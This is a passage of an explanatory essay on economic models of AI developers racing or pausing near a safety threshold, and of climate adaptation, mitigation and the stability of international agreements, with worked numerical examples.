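| | Hazard | g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Lower hazard | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |
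| Faster safety | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Pacing, but not racing |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Racing and pacing |

Halving the hazard gives firms less reason to fear a race but doesn't reduce the profits from it. Faster safety progress lets a firm that paces develop faster, so it gives up less. These effects can offset each other because the outcome depends on the ratio of the effective hazard to 1 − g, where g rises with faster safety progress. If the hazard is halved, g has to rise from 0.5 to at least 0.6 for pacing to remain possible.

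The paper's general result, Proposition 1, is that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience each favour pacing or make no difference. Faster safety progress makes a race less dangerous, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly, but it also reduces the extra growth that a race brings. The effect on growth is at least as strong as the effect on danger if the hazard rises no more than in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Patience matters only if the hazard rises with that distance, because the worst dangers then come late in the race.

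It can be hard to tell whether a real defence would raise the threshold or lower the hazard. For example, software that finds and repairs flaws in other organisations' networks might allow society to live safely with more capable models, or it might only make disaster less likely once a model is beyond the threshold.

Unlike a steady stream of improvements, a single improvement delays the choice between racing and pacing without making pacing any more attractive. Suppose a new testing method raises the threshold by 0.2 all at once while g stays at 0.5. Two firms at the old threshold can then race safely for 0.4 units of time until they reach the new one, where they face the same choice as before.

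A single improvement could matter more if the firms have already gone too far. Even when pacing is an equilibrium, two firms that are level will pause to let safety catch up only if the wait is short enough. In the example with a hazard of 0.8, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 (the value in the paper's illustrations), they pause only if they are less than about 0.05 above the threshold. Racing firms cover that distance in a tenth of a unit of time, and beyond it they race forever. With g = 0.7, the limit rises to about 0.11. A single improvement that raised the threshold enough to bring the firms back within the limit could therefore turn a race into a pause.

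### When lower hazard raises total risk

A defence that leads firms to race can raise or lower total risk, depending on how likely they were to pace without it. Suppose two firms start level on the threshold. Without the defence, they might both race or both pace. If both race at a hazard of 0.8, the probability of disaster by time 1 is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%. If both pace, it is zero. A defence that halves the hazard to 0.4 ensures that they race, with a 33% chance of disaster. It therefore raises total risk only if the firms would otherwise have paced with a probability of more than about 40%.

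The break-even point falls over longer periods because continued racing will probably lead to disaster eventually, even at the lower hazard. By time 5, the chance of disaster is 98% with a hazard of 0.8 and 86% with a hazard of 0.4. Over that period, the defence raises total risk if the probability that the firms would have paced throughout without it is more than about 12%. The shorter period is more appropriate if a slowdown of a few years would be enough, perhaps because alignment research would have solved the problem by then.

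Neither break-even point applies to every defence that lowers the hazard. Cutting the hazard from 0.8 to 0.6 leaves pacing possible and makes a race less dangerous, so it does no harm unless it changes which equilibrium the firms expect. The worst case is a cut to just below 0.5, which ends pacing and still leaves a 39% chance of disaster by time 1. Any cut below that is a gain because the firms are already racing.

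These figures depend on a sharp line between safe and unsafe capabilities. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model with no such line and no safety progress. The danger comes from developing new capabilities rather than from having them, and it ends once both firms have stopped for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they both stop around the point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit.

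Defence can backfire in this setting too. Suppose that each firm's own progress raises its profits at a constant rate of 1, that its rival's progress lowers them at some smaller constant rate, and that the hazard equals the level of the leading capability. The formulas in Fudenberg and Koh imply that the firms stop at a capability of 1, after running a 39% risk of disaster. If a defence halves the hazard at every level, they continue to a capability of 2 and the total risk rises to 63%, because the hazard still climbs from 0 to 1 but takes twice as long to do so. A firm without rivals would stop at the same points, so competition does not cause the extra risk. The firms gain from the extra progress, and the additional risk is a problem mainly for everyone else.

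However, competition often increases risk compensation, according to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive model of the trade-off between safety and performance.

### More than two firms

The AI frontier has more than two developers, and in most models additional developers make restraint harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. In the main scenario, racing labs each use 11% when there are two of them, 50% when there are three and the maximum of 95% when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. These numbers are illustrative rather than estimates, and they depend on the assumption that the number of labs doesn't affect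 the total danger at a given research share. If each new lab adds its own danger, the labs may slow down as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

A model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn gives a similar result. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm in the model divides its resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. If one firm can credibly commit to going slower, the others slow down too. This response is weak in Gan's scenario. When one of three labs cuts its capability research to almost nothing, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets about a quarter of the safety gain that the same limit on all three would bring.

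Restraint may still be possible with more than two firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for why firms stop applies to any number of firms, provided that each sees immediately when another stops.

### Where safety progress comes from

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that the developers don't affect the speed of safety progress and that nobody pays for it. This fits government-funded research better than the companies' own research. As with restraint, a company that moves staff and computing power to safety makes the whole sacrifice but shares the benefit with its rival, so each has a reason to leave the work to the other.

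Safety progress might also depend on how fast the firms develop AI. If defenders need the most capable AI, as Michael Sentonas argues, g would fall when the firms pace. Pacing would then be slower than the model implies, and therefore less attractive.

Gan's results give another reason to doubt that faster safety progress always encourages restraint. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the three labs raise the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if the labs had kept to their old pace. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

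The two models give different results because only one includes a safe speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that paces runs no risk, so faster safety progress raises the reward for pacing. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger at every level of capability but never eliminates it. When safety research is more productive, each month of delay removes a larger fraction of the remaining danger, but there is also less danger left to remove. Labs can therefore respond by racing harder or less hard. When safety research is a quarter less productive than in the main scenario, they also race harder, at the maximum of 95%.

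This partial offsetting still leaves the world safer than before, but much less safe than an agreement would. Even if safety research became twice as productive, the racing labs in Gan's model would face a 44% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research would reduce the chance to about 6% without any improvement in safety research.

### What kind of disaster the firms fear

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms care only about their profits, and the disaster ends those profits. A real company might not fear a disaster that killed strangers or shut down hospitals but left the company in business. The two economists note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account.

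The same assumption implies that defences against harms that fall entirely on the public cannot weaken restraint among companies, because those harms never gave the companies a reason to hold back. Hardening hospital networks would therefore do less to undermine an agreement among AI companies than protecting the AI industry itself. This reasoning does not apply to a government negotiating over restraint, because a government does count the damage to hospitals.

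Fear of a shared disaster may also fail to restrain the firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way. It therefore cancels out when a player decides whether to deploy or wait, so the players race however bad the catastrophe would be. If that is right, defence can't make the race any worse. Whether fear restrains a firm depends on whether the firm believes that holding back changes the chance of disaster, which can depend, as in any coordination game, on what it expects its rival to do.

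How quickly the danger grows also matters. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety progress does not always end racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formulas imply that racing remains an equilibrium at every value of g if the hazard is at most 4 times the distance. If the hazard is at most twice the distance, permanent pacing is never an equilibrium. As g approaches 1, the danger of a race and the profit from it shrink in the same proportion, so even very rapid safety progress can't make pacing the better choice.

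The paper doesn't cover a hazard that accelerates with distance. If the hazard rose with the square of the distance, the danger of a race would shrink faster than the profit from it as g approached 1. Fast enough safety progress would then leave each firm better off racing, because firms would drift beyond the threshold so slowly that they could collect the extra profit for a long time before the danger became serious. Investing in safety research could therefore weaken restraint, just as a lower hazard does.

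## How adaptation changes countries' emissions

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* choose how fast to develop, but they cannot buy defences. Climate economists have models with both kinds of choice, in which each country decides how much to emit and how much to adapt. In most of these models, countries that can adapt emit more. The effect on what they could gain from an agreement varies more, depending on how severe the damage would otherwise be and whether countries adapt before they set their emissions.

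### The standard model

Breton and Sbragia (2025), in *Adaptation and mitigation strategies against climate change*, survey this literature and put much of it into a common form. The welfare of country i is

Wᵢ = B(eᵢ) − D(E, aᵢ) − C(aᵢ)

where eᵢ is the country's own emissions, E is the total emissions of all countries and aᵢ is the country's adaptation. B is the benefit of the production that causes the emissions, D is the damage from climate change and C is the cost of adapting. Everyone's emissions add to a country's damage, but only its own adaptation reduces it. The model therefore covers sea walls better than it covers, say, research into drought-resistant crops that any country could plant.

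A country that acts alone raises its emissions until the benefit of one more unit equals the damage it does to that country. Countries that cooperate fully also count the damage they do to one another, so they emit less. In both cases, each country adapts until the last unit of adaptation costs as much as the damage it prevents.

Adaptation changes how much a country emits by changing the damage from one more unit of emissions, which economists write as D_E. Most models assume that adaptation reduces D_E (D_Ea < 0). A country with a good sea wall loses less from another centimetre of sea-level rise than a country without one, so it gains less by cutting emissions. Likewise, a sea wall prevents less damage when the sea rises less. Adaptation and mitigation are therefore substitutes in these models.

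*Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2013) finds that adaptation and mitigation are in general substitutes in the economic sense, meaning that a fall in the cost of one leads to less of the other. Even a single planner who cared about the whole world would allow higher emissions if adaptation became cheaper. Many people call the two complementary, which the paper accepts if it means only that countries should usually do both, and should do more of both if they expect worse damage. *The complementarity and comparability of climate change adaptation and mitigation* (Watkiss, Benzie and Klein, 2015) finds the same split in usage, with much of the economic literature reporting that they are substitutes and the scientific literature describing them as complementary in policy terms.

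The result can reverse if adaptation makes further emissions more harmful. For example, a levee might hold back floods of up to three metres and then collapse. Without the levee, each metre of water does 10 units of damage. With it, the first three metres do none and the fourth does 40. The country then has less reason to prevent the first three metres but four times as much reason to prevent the fourth. Bayramoglu and colleagues, whose 2018 model Breton and Sbragia describe, allow for this possibility but think that adaptation to climate change most likely makes further emissions less harmful.

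### A worked example with two countries

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how large the effects can be. Two identical countries each get a benefit of e(2 − e) from emitting e, suffer damage of (E − a)² and pay a² to adapt. Breton and Sbragia use this form with adjustable weights on damage and adaptation, both set to 1 here. If damage didn't matter, each country would emit 1.

Consider first the case where adaptation is impossible. One more unit of emissions brings a country a benefit of 2 − 2e and causes it 2E of damage. Since E = 2e, each country emits until 2 − 2e = 4e, which gives e = 1/3. Total emissions are 0.67, and each country's welfare is 5/9 − 4/9, or 0.11. If the countries cooperate, they count the damage to both, so the condition becomes 2 − 2e = 8e. Each then emits 0.2 and has a welfare of 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Cooperation therefore raises each country's welfare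 by 0.089.

Each country now chooses its adaptation at the same time as its emissions. The last unit of adaptation costs 2a and prevents 2(E − a) of damage, so each country sets a = E/2. One more unit of emissions then does 2(E − a) = E of damage to each country, instead of 2E. When countries act alone, 2 − 2e = 2e, so each emits 0.5 and total emissions rise to 1.00. Each country's welfare is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. Under full cooperation, 2 − 2e = 4e, so each country emits 1/3, adapts by 1/3 and has a welfare of 0.33.

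| | Total emissions | Adaptation per country | Welfare per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, each acts alone | 0.67 | none | 0.11 |
| No adaptation, full cooperation | 0.40 | none | 0.20 |
| Adaptation alongside emissions, each acts alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Adaptation committed first, each acts alone | 1.08 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Adaptation and full cooperation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

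Adaptation raises total emissions by half, but it also more than doubles countries' welfare when they act alone. Their welfare is higher with adaptation and no agreement (0.25) than with an agreement and no adaptation (0.20). Adaptation reduces the welfare gain from cooperating only slightly, from 0.089 to 0.083. But as a share of each country's welfare without an agreement, the gain falls from 80% to 33%, which could matter if negotiating an agreement has its own costs.

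Adaptation can also increase the gain from cooperating. If damage and adaptation both cost four times as much, at 4(E − a)² and 4a², the gain rises from 0.046 without adaptation to 0.071 with it. Without adaptation, the damage is so severe that countries cut almost all their emissions, down to 0.11 each, even without an agreement, so an agreement can achieve little more. With adaptation they emit 0.20 each, which leaves more for an agreement to cut. Similarly, in the two-actor AI game, actors who stood to lose 60 held back without an agreement and needed one only after defences had reduced the loss.

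### How countries respond to each other's cuts

When one country cuts its emissions, others may respond by emitting more, a problem known as leakage. In the example without adaptation, a country does best by emitting e = (1 − f)/2, where f is the other country's emissions. If the other country cuts its emissions by 0.1, the first country emits 0.05 more, offsetting half the cut.

Adaptation can weaken leakage or even reverse it. Ebert and Welsch (2011), in *Optimal response functions in global pollution problems can be upward-sloping*, introduced a condition that decides which happens. It depends on the sign of what they call vulnerability:

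υ = D_EE − (D_Ea)² / (D_aa + C″)

The first term, D_EE, measures how fast the damage from one more unit of emissions grows as total emissions rise. If D_EE is large, cuts by other countries make a country's own emissions much less harmful to it, so it emits more. The second term measures an opposing effect. When others cut, the country needs less adaptation and buys less, which makes its own emissions more harmful to it. This effect is strong if adaptation greatly reduces the damage from extra emissions (a large D_Ea) and if the country readily changes how much it adapts. It does so when the returns to adaptation diminish slowly (a small D_aa) and the marginal cost of adaptation rises slowly (a small C″).

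If υ is positive, the first effect is stronger and there is leakage, but if υ is negative, a country responds to others' cuts by cutting its own emissions. When others' emissions change slightly, the country's own emissions change by −υ/(υ − B″) times as much, where B″ measures how quickly the benefit of extra emissions diminishes.

In the worked example, D_EE, D_aa and C″ are all 2, while D_Ea and B″ are both −2. Vulnerability is therefore 2 − 4/4 = 1, compared with 2 without adaptation. With adaptation, each country offsets a third of the other's cut instead of half. Adaptation thus raises emissions but makes a unilateral cut more effective.

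For a case with negative υ, let damage be E(1 − a) and the cost of adaptation be 2a². Without adaptation, each country emits 0.5 whatever the other does. With adaptation, υ is −1/4, and each country cuts its emissions by a seventh of any cut the other makes. A negative υ makes countries follow one another's cuts, but adaptation can still raise total emissions, as it does here, from 1 to 1.33.

The sign of υ also determines whether it helps for one country to lead. Eisenack and Kähler, in a 2016 model that Breton and Sbragia review, show that both countries can gain from one country's commitment if the other has a negative υ, because the other will then follow a cut with its own. With a positive υ, a selfish leader has an incentive to emit more. In the main worked example, a country that could commit first would emit 0.64 instead of 0.5, knowing that the other would then reduce its emissions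 to 0.45. Negative values of υ may be hard to find, because they require an unusual damage function in which the damage from extra emissions grows slowly and adaptation reduces it steeply.

Leakage also means that one country's adaptation can hurt another. If only one of the two countries in the example can adapt, it emits 0.6 and the other cuts back to 0.2. The first country's welfare rises from 0.11 to 0.52, while the second's falls to −0.28. *Adaptation and Mitigation in Global Pollution Problems* (Ebert and Welsch) also finds that when one country gets better at adapting, both don't necessarily benefit.

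### Adapting early to shift the burden

A country can exploit this response if it adapts before anyone decides on emissions, as Zehaie (2005) explains in *Environmental Policy and the Properties of Environmental Damages*. A country that has already protected itself suffers less from pollution, so it has less reason to cut emissions. Its neighbours expect it to pollute more, so they make more of the cuts themselves. Because protection leads other countries to cut more, as well as reducing damage at home, the country invests more in it than it otherwise would.

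Adaptation commits a country only if it is hard to undo, as dykes are. A farmer, by contrast, can switch to a hardier crop at any time. According to Breton and Sbragia, Zehaie's 2009 article found that adaptation has no strategic effect if countries choose it at the same time as their emissions or afterwards.

In the worked example, suppose the countries first commit to adaptation levels a₁ and a₂ and then choose emissions separately. Solving the second stage first gives

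e₁ = (1 + 2a₁ − a₂)/3 and E = (2 + a₁ + a₂)/3

If country 1 adds 0.3 to its adaptation, its own emissions rise by 0.2, country 2's fall by 0.1, and the total rises by 0.1. Each country takes this into account when it chooses its adaptation in the first stage. Country 1's welfare is then 1 − 2x² − a₁², where x = E − a₁ = (2 + a₂ − 2a₁)/3 is its remaining exposure to pollution. Its best choice is a₁ = (8 + 4a₂)/17, and country 2's formula is the same with the subscripts swapped, so each country adapts more when the other does. In equilibrium, both adapt by 8/13, or about 0.62. Total emissions are then 14/13, or about 1.08, and each country's welfare is 33/169, or about 0.195.

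Neither country benefits from adapting early, because both try to shift the burden at once. If both started with adaptation at 0.50, country 1 could raise its own to 0.59, which would increase its welfare from 0.25 to 0.26 and reduce country 2's to 0.19. But country 2 has the same incentive, and when both act on it, each is worse off than if neither had been able to commit. Early adaptation removes about 40% of the welfare gained from adaptation, but both countries are still better off than if they couldn't adapt at all.

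Breton and Sbragia's *Adaptation to Climate Change* (2017) extends this analysis to any number of identical countries, some of which cooperate while the rest act alone. When countries adapt before choosing their emissions, both groups bear higher costs and adapt more than they would if they made the two decisions together. The cooperating countries also cut their emissions less, while the others sometimes cut more. The cooperating countries adapt more and bear higher costs than the others. Some of these comparisons rest on numerical checks instead of proofs. The number of cooperating countries is also fixed in advance, so the results cannot show whether an agreement would form.

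Zehaie thinks countries are most tempted to adapt too much when they expect to cooperate on emissions but not on adaptation, as in most international environmental agreements. An agreement calls for larger cuts than countries would make alone, so each country has more to shift onto others. If adapting early lets a country negotiate a smaller share of the cuts, it has good reason to over-invest in adaptation.

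This result depends on how the agreement divides the cuts. In the worked example, the countries benefit equally from emitting, so a plan that maximises their combined welfare always gives them equal emissions, whichever has adapted more. Extra adaptation by one country raises both countries' emissions by the same amount, and the extra damage cancels the first country's small benefit from emitting more. Two countries that are certain of such an agreement each adapt by only 0.33 and reach the full-cooperation welfare of 0.33. Zehaie's warning therefore applies to agreements that require smaller cuts from a country because it has adapted.

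An agreement can achieve less if countries have already adapted in the expectation that there won't be one. If they choose adaptation alongside emissions, an agreement on emissions alone gives each of them the full gain of 0.083, because they adjust their adaptation to the lower emissions. But if each has already committed to adaptation of 0.62 because it expected no agreement, they can't recover the excess. The best they can then do is emit 0.45 each, which raises welfare from 0.195 to 0.238, a gain of 0.043, or about half as much. An agreement on both adaptation and emissions, reached before either country adapted, would have raised welfare by 0.138 from the same starting point.

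*The impact of adaptation on the stability of international environmental agreements* (Breton and Sbragia, 2017) finds that even when countries agree on both measures, cooperation on emissions breaks down if they can leave the agreement after building their defences.

### When emission cuts make adaptation cheaper

In all these cases, a given amount of adaptation costs the same however much countries emit. Ingham and colleagues find that adaptation and mitigation can be complements in the special case where emission cuts make adaptation cheaper. For instance, raising a sea wall by a metre may be cheaper if the sea is rising slowly than if it is rising so fast that the city must also rebuild the wall's foundations.

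Suppose a country expects damage of 20 if emissions are low and 24 if they are high, and that adaptation would halve the damage in either case. As in the standard model, adaptation prevents more damage if emissions are high (12 instead of 10), so if it cost the same in both cases, adaptation and cutting emissions would be substitutes. But suppose adaptation costs 6 if emissions are low and 11 if they are high. A country that doesn't adapt loses 4 more if emissions are high. A country that adapts loses 7 more, because its remaining damage and adaptation costs add up to 10 + 6 = 16 with low emissions and 12 + 11 = 23 with high ones. The country that plans to adapt therefore has more reason to want low emissions.

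Adaptation strengthens the case for cutting emissions only if higher emissions raise its cost by more than they raise its usefulness. If adaptation with high emissions cost 7 instead of 11, the difference for the adapting country would be only 3, and adaptation would again weaken the case for cutting. Ihori and McGuire's island, where dikes made stockpiling cheaper, is a similar case.

In other models, adaptation helps mitigation for different reasons. *Adaptation for mitigation* (Ikefuji, Magnus and Sakamoto, 2014) models a rich North and a poor South in which pollution slows the growth of people's skills and knowledge (human capital). If the North helps the South adapt, both regions may find it easier to cut pollution. This effect takes time, so a single-period model would miss it.

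Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2013), in *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, use a simulation of the economy and the climate to find the cheapest mix of policies that meets a target for stabilising greenhouse gases. That mix begins with heavy investment in mitigation and leaves most adaptation spending until a few decades later. They conclude that being able to adapt makes mitigation cheaper but doesn't justify delaying it, and they call the two complements. But the target limits how far adaptation can replace emission cuts, so this is weaker evidence about countries still deciding whether to accept a target.

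Theoretical results differ across kinds of adaptation. *Adaptation Funding and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* describes the research as mostly theoretical and reports no clear consensus on how adaptation affects emission cuts. Under the standard assumptions, the usual result is that countries cut emissions less when they adapt more (substitution), while particular conditions are needed for adaptation to increase cuts (complementarity).

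### AI defences built before talks begin

None of these models is about AI, so we can only infer how they apply to AI defences. The timing results apply most directly to defences that last for years and protect mainly their owner, such as a power grid rebuilt to withstand AI attacks. If states build such defences because they expect talks to fail, a later limit on AI development may be worth less to them, as in the example where the gain from an agreement fell by half. A government commits itself to much less when it uses a monitoring service that it can cancel or scale back.

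Whether early defence shifts the burden onto a rival depends on how the rival responds. In the climate example, a country emits less when its neighbour emits more, but an AI actor might speed up because its rival has. Both responses are possible in the two-actor game. When each actor faced a possible loss of 60, one that protected itself alone gained by racing while its rival held back. But suppose each starts with a possible loss of 45 and both are holding back. If A alone cuts its possible loss to 30, it will race, and B's best response is to race too. A's payoff then falls from 10 to 5, even if the defence was free. An actor that foresaw this would refuse the defence, or at least want a binding agreement before building it.

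An AI agreement could also encourage states to overinvest in defences that protect only themselves, if securing their own networks let them claim a higher limit on AI development. Giving similar states equal limits would remove this incentive. But if a defence made a state's AI development less dangerous to everyone, a higher limit would reward a reduction in shared risk.

Some AI defences may resemble the levee. Suppose a filter reliably stops current models from helping with cyberattacks but would fail completely with a much more capable model. Organisations might depend on the filter and drop older precautions, so the more capable model would do more harm than if the filter had never existed. That would strengthen the case for limiting AI capabilities to just below the level at which the filter fails. But the actors would need to know roughly where that level was, and a defence that has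 worked so far may lead them to overestimate it.

Slower AI development might also make defence cheaper, just as slower warming can make adaptation cheaper. A hospital with two years to replace vulnerable equipment can do so during normal upgrades, but one with two months may have to shut down wards. Actors who relied on this kind of defence would have another reason to want a slowdown. A company that searches its software for unknown flaws may have reason to oppose one, since it may need the strongest model it can get.

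## How adaptation changes who joins a climate agreement

Countries that can adapt usually emit more, but they might still join an agreement to emit less. A country's decision depends on what it would get by staying out, since outsiders benefit from the members' cuts without cutting as much themselves. Adaptation makes staying out safer, because a well-protected country suffers less if the agreement fails. But it also reduces the cuts that members ask of one another, so a country gives up less by joining.

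In most models, agreements either stay small whether or not countries can adapt, or grow large only when they have little to achieve. The main exception is in models where countries adapt before they choose how much to emit, and the agreement limits adaptation as well as emissions.

### The membership test

Economists call an agreement of a given size stable, or self-enforcing, if no member would be better off leaving and no outsider would be better off joining.

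Suppose there are ten identical countries. When any country cuts a unit of emissions, every country gains 1. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because a second would cost it more than it gains. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so each cuts 3 units in a group of three and 10 units in a group of ten.

| Members | Total cuts | Welfare of a member | Welfare of an outsider |
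|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A member of a three-country agreement gets 11.5 and would get the same if it left, so it has no reason to leave. A member of a four-country agreement gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving. The gain from leaving is much larger in an agreement of all ten countries, where a country that left would lose 18 in benefits from lower emissions but save 49.5 in costs. The largest stable agreement therefore has three members. It raises the ten countries' combined welfare from 95 to 143, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 500.

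According to Breton and Sbragia's survey, if members and outsiders choose their emissions at the same time, the usual result is that stable agreements have two or three members, however many countries there are.

The test assumes that when one country leaves, the others stay in the agreement and only adjust their emissions cuts. Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016), in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game*, point out that this is the mildest punishment a leaver could face, so the test gives a pessimistic estimate of what countries can sustain.

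### Broad agreements that achieve little

Agreements can be larger if members commit to their emissions before outsiders choose theirs. Members can then cut less, knowing that outsiders will make up part of the difference, so membership is less of a burden. The economist Scott Barrett showed in *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that even an agreement of all countries can be stable in this case. But he found broad participation only where full cooperation would add little to what countries achieve separately, a result economists call the paradox of cooperation.

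*The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2021) tests whether adaptation removes the paradox. In one set of simulations, a hundred countries can both cut emissions and adapt, and the members of an agreement move first. When emission cuts are expensive, full cooperation would raise total welfare by 136%, but only three countries join, raising it by 1.9%. As cuts become cheaper, more countries join, but the possible gain shrinks. Fifteen join when full cooperation would add 0.27%. All hundred join when cuts are so cheap that countries acting alone would make nearly all the cuts worth making, and the gain from the agreement rounds to zero.

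The number of signatures on an agreement is therefore a poor measure of its success.

### When countries match one another's cuts

Countries outside a climate agreement normally undermine it by emitting more as its members emit less. Under the unusual conditions described in the previous section, adaptation reverses this response, so these countries also cut emissions when members do.

An agreement is more attractive to join when outsiders match the members' emissions cuts with cuts of their own instead of offsetting them. Matching can also keep countries in a very large agreement. If countries adapt much less as emissions fall, each further cut brings more benefit than the last, so a country that left an agreement covering every country would lose some of the most valuable cuts.

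Bayramoglu and colleagues found that adaptation could lead all countries to join an agreement, but rarely. In one set of simulations with ten countries, the agreement always had three members without adaptation. With adaptation, it still had three members in 2,616 of the 2,620 valid combinations of costs and benefits, and all ten countries joined in the other four. These counts aren't probabilities, because the researchers chose the range of values.

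In the four cases of full membership, adaptation raised total emission cuts to about four times what three countries would have achieved without it. Across all 2,620 cases, however, adaptation reduced average cuts to less than a third of what they would otherwise have been.

The agreements of all ten countries raised total welfare by only about 1.4% over no agreement, almost exactly the average gain from the three-country agreements. The gain was small because, in those four cases, countries that adapted but made no agreement were already nearly as well off as countries that cooperated fully but could not adapt.

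Where countries did not match one another's cuts, adaptation could make an agreement unstable. In another set of simulations, two countries joined an agreement in all 1,701 cases when no country could adapt. When countries could adapt, 1,596 of those cases had no stable agreement. But the lost agreements had raised welfare by only about 3% on average, and welfare was on average 77% higher with adaptation and no agreement than with an agreement and no adaptation.

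Finus and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a model of a hundred countries. When countries matched one another's cuts and full cooperation would have raised welfare by 176%, only three countries joined, raising welfare by 0.21%. All hundred joined only where full cooperation would add about 0.01% or less. Even then, an agreement among three was also stable, so the countries could have stopped at three.

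Finus and colleagues found one exception to the paradox. If emission cuts make adaptation more effective instead of less necessary, countries will want to adapt more when emissions are lower. If countries also match one another's cuts strongly enough, all of them can join the agreement and gain enormously. After an extensive search, the researchers found only one study claiming that emission cuts make adaptation more effective, for flood prevention along the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers.

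Breton and Sbragia's survey describes a 2022 model by Borrero and Rubio in which adaptation can remove at most a given share of a country's vulnerability to climate damage. With a hundred countries, an agreement that includes all of them is stable only if that share is above 99.9%. Otherwise, an agreement that limits emissions has three members. Borrero and Rubio consider such effective adaptation unrealistic, although the required share is lower when there are fewer countries.

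### When each country either cuts or doesn't

In *Dikes versus windmills* (2020), Barrett modelled countries that make two all-or-nothing choices, first whether to cut emissions and then whether to adapt. The members of an agreement again move before the outsiders. According to the survey, Barrett found that making adaptation available never reduces the number of participants and may increase it, even if no country ends up adapting.

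A simple example with made-up numbers shows one way this can happen. Suppose each country's emissions cut costs it 2.8 and prevents 1 of damage in each of ten countries, including its own. Two countries would not cut together, because each would pay 2.8 for a benefit of 2, but three would, because each would get a benefit of 3. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop cutting.

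Now suppose every country adapts and halves its damage. Each cut prevents only 0.5 of damage per country, so cutting is worthwhile only with at least six members. Again, nobody wants to leave, because the remaining five would stop cutting. Adaptation has doubled the number of countries that cut emissions, but it has reduced the agreement's total gain, after costs, from 21.6 to 13.2, because each cut prevents less damage.

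Barrett's result depends on these all-or-nothing choices. When countries can choose how much to cut emissions, adaptation sometimes reduces participation, as it did in simulations by Bayramoglu and colleagues.

### When adaptation comes first

In the models so far, countries adapt at the same time as they choose their emissions, or afterwards. Breton and Sbragia reverse the order in their paper on the stability of agreements. Countries decide whether to join, then each commits to adaptation that protects only itself and that it can't undo, and finally they choose their emissions. The agreement can cover emissions, adaptation, or both.

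An agreement on emissions alone never has more than two members, regardless of how much or when countries adapt. Each member of a group of ten cuts ten times as much as an outsider with the same remaining exposure to climate damage. A country that leaves escapes this extra effort while the others continue to cooperate. In any group of three or more, at least one member would gain more from cutting less than it would lose from the resulting rise in emissions.

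Unequal adaptation doesn't help hold an agreement together. An agreement that maximises its members' combined welfare requires the same emissions cut from each of them, but members that have adapted more benefit less from the cuts. Breton and Sbragia prove that in any agreement with three or more members, a member that has adapted more than the average would gain by leaving.

The same problem can prevent an agreement between two countries. In the previous section's example, suppose one country has already adapted by 0.5 and the other by 0.3. An agreement on emissions would raise their combined welfare from 0.48 to 0.62. But the better-protected country's welfare would fall from 0.37 to 0.29, while the other's would rise from 0.11 to 0.32. The better-protected country would refuse to join unless the other paid it or accepted a larger share of the cuts.

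An agreement that also covers adaptation can include many more countries. Breton and Sbragia attribute this to how countries respond to one another. When one country cuts its emissions, others emit more, which rewards those that stay out. But each country does more early adaptation when others do, so a country that leaves in order to adapt more prompts others to do the same.

In these agreements, countries cooperate on adaptation by doing less of it, unlike in the debate over whether rich countries should pay for more adaptation in poor ones. In the two-country example, if the countries agree only to limit their adaptation, each adapts by 0.36 instead of 0.62. Being less protected gives them more reason to cut emissions, so total emissions fall from 1.08 to 0.91 even though the agreement doesn't cover them. Each country's welfare rises from 0.195 to 0.27.

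Breton and Sbragia consider a hundred countries that would suffer fairly severe climate damage and can adapt very cheaply. They calculate the effects relative to having no agreement, and count climate damage, emission cuts and adaptation as costs.

| What the agreement covers | Members | Change in emissions | Change in total costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions only | None | None | None |
| Adaptation only | 76 | −15% | −27% |
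| Both | 66 | −23% | −39% |
| Both, but members abandon the emission cuts | 66 at first | −22% | −38% |
| Both, with all 100 countries | Not stable | −92% | −91% |

Without an agreement, adaptation makes up 99.8% of these countries' costs. Each country spends heavily on protection that it needs partly because the others also spend on protection. The stable agreements save money mainly by reducing this spending.

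With other costs and damages, anywhere from two to all hundred countries join the agreement on both measures. More countries join when climate damage is high compared with the costs of adapting and cutting emissions, which is also when they can gain most from cooperating. In the most favourable cases, all hundred countries join and their total costs fall by more than 99%. The paradox of cooperation therefore doesn't hold in this model.

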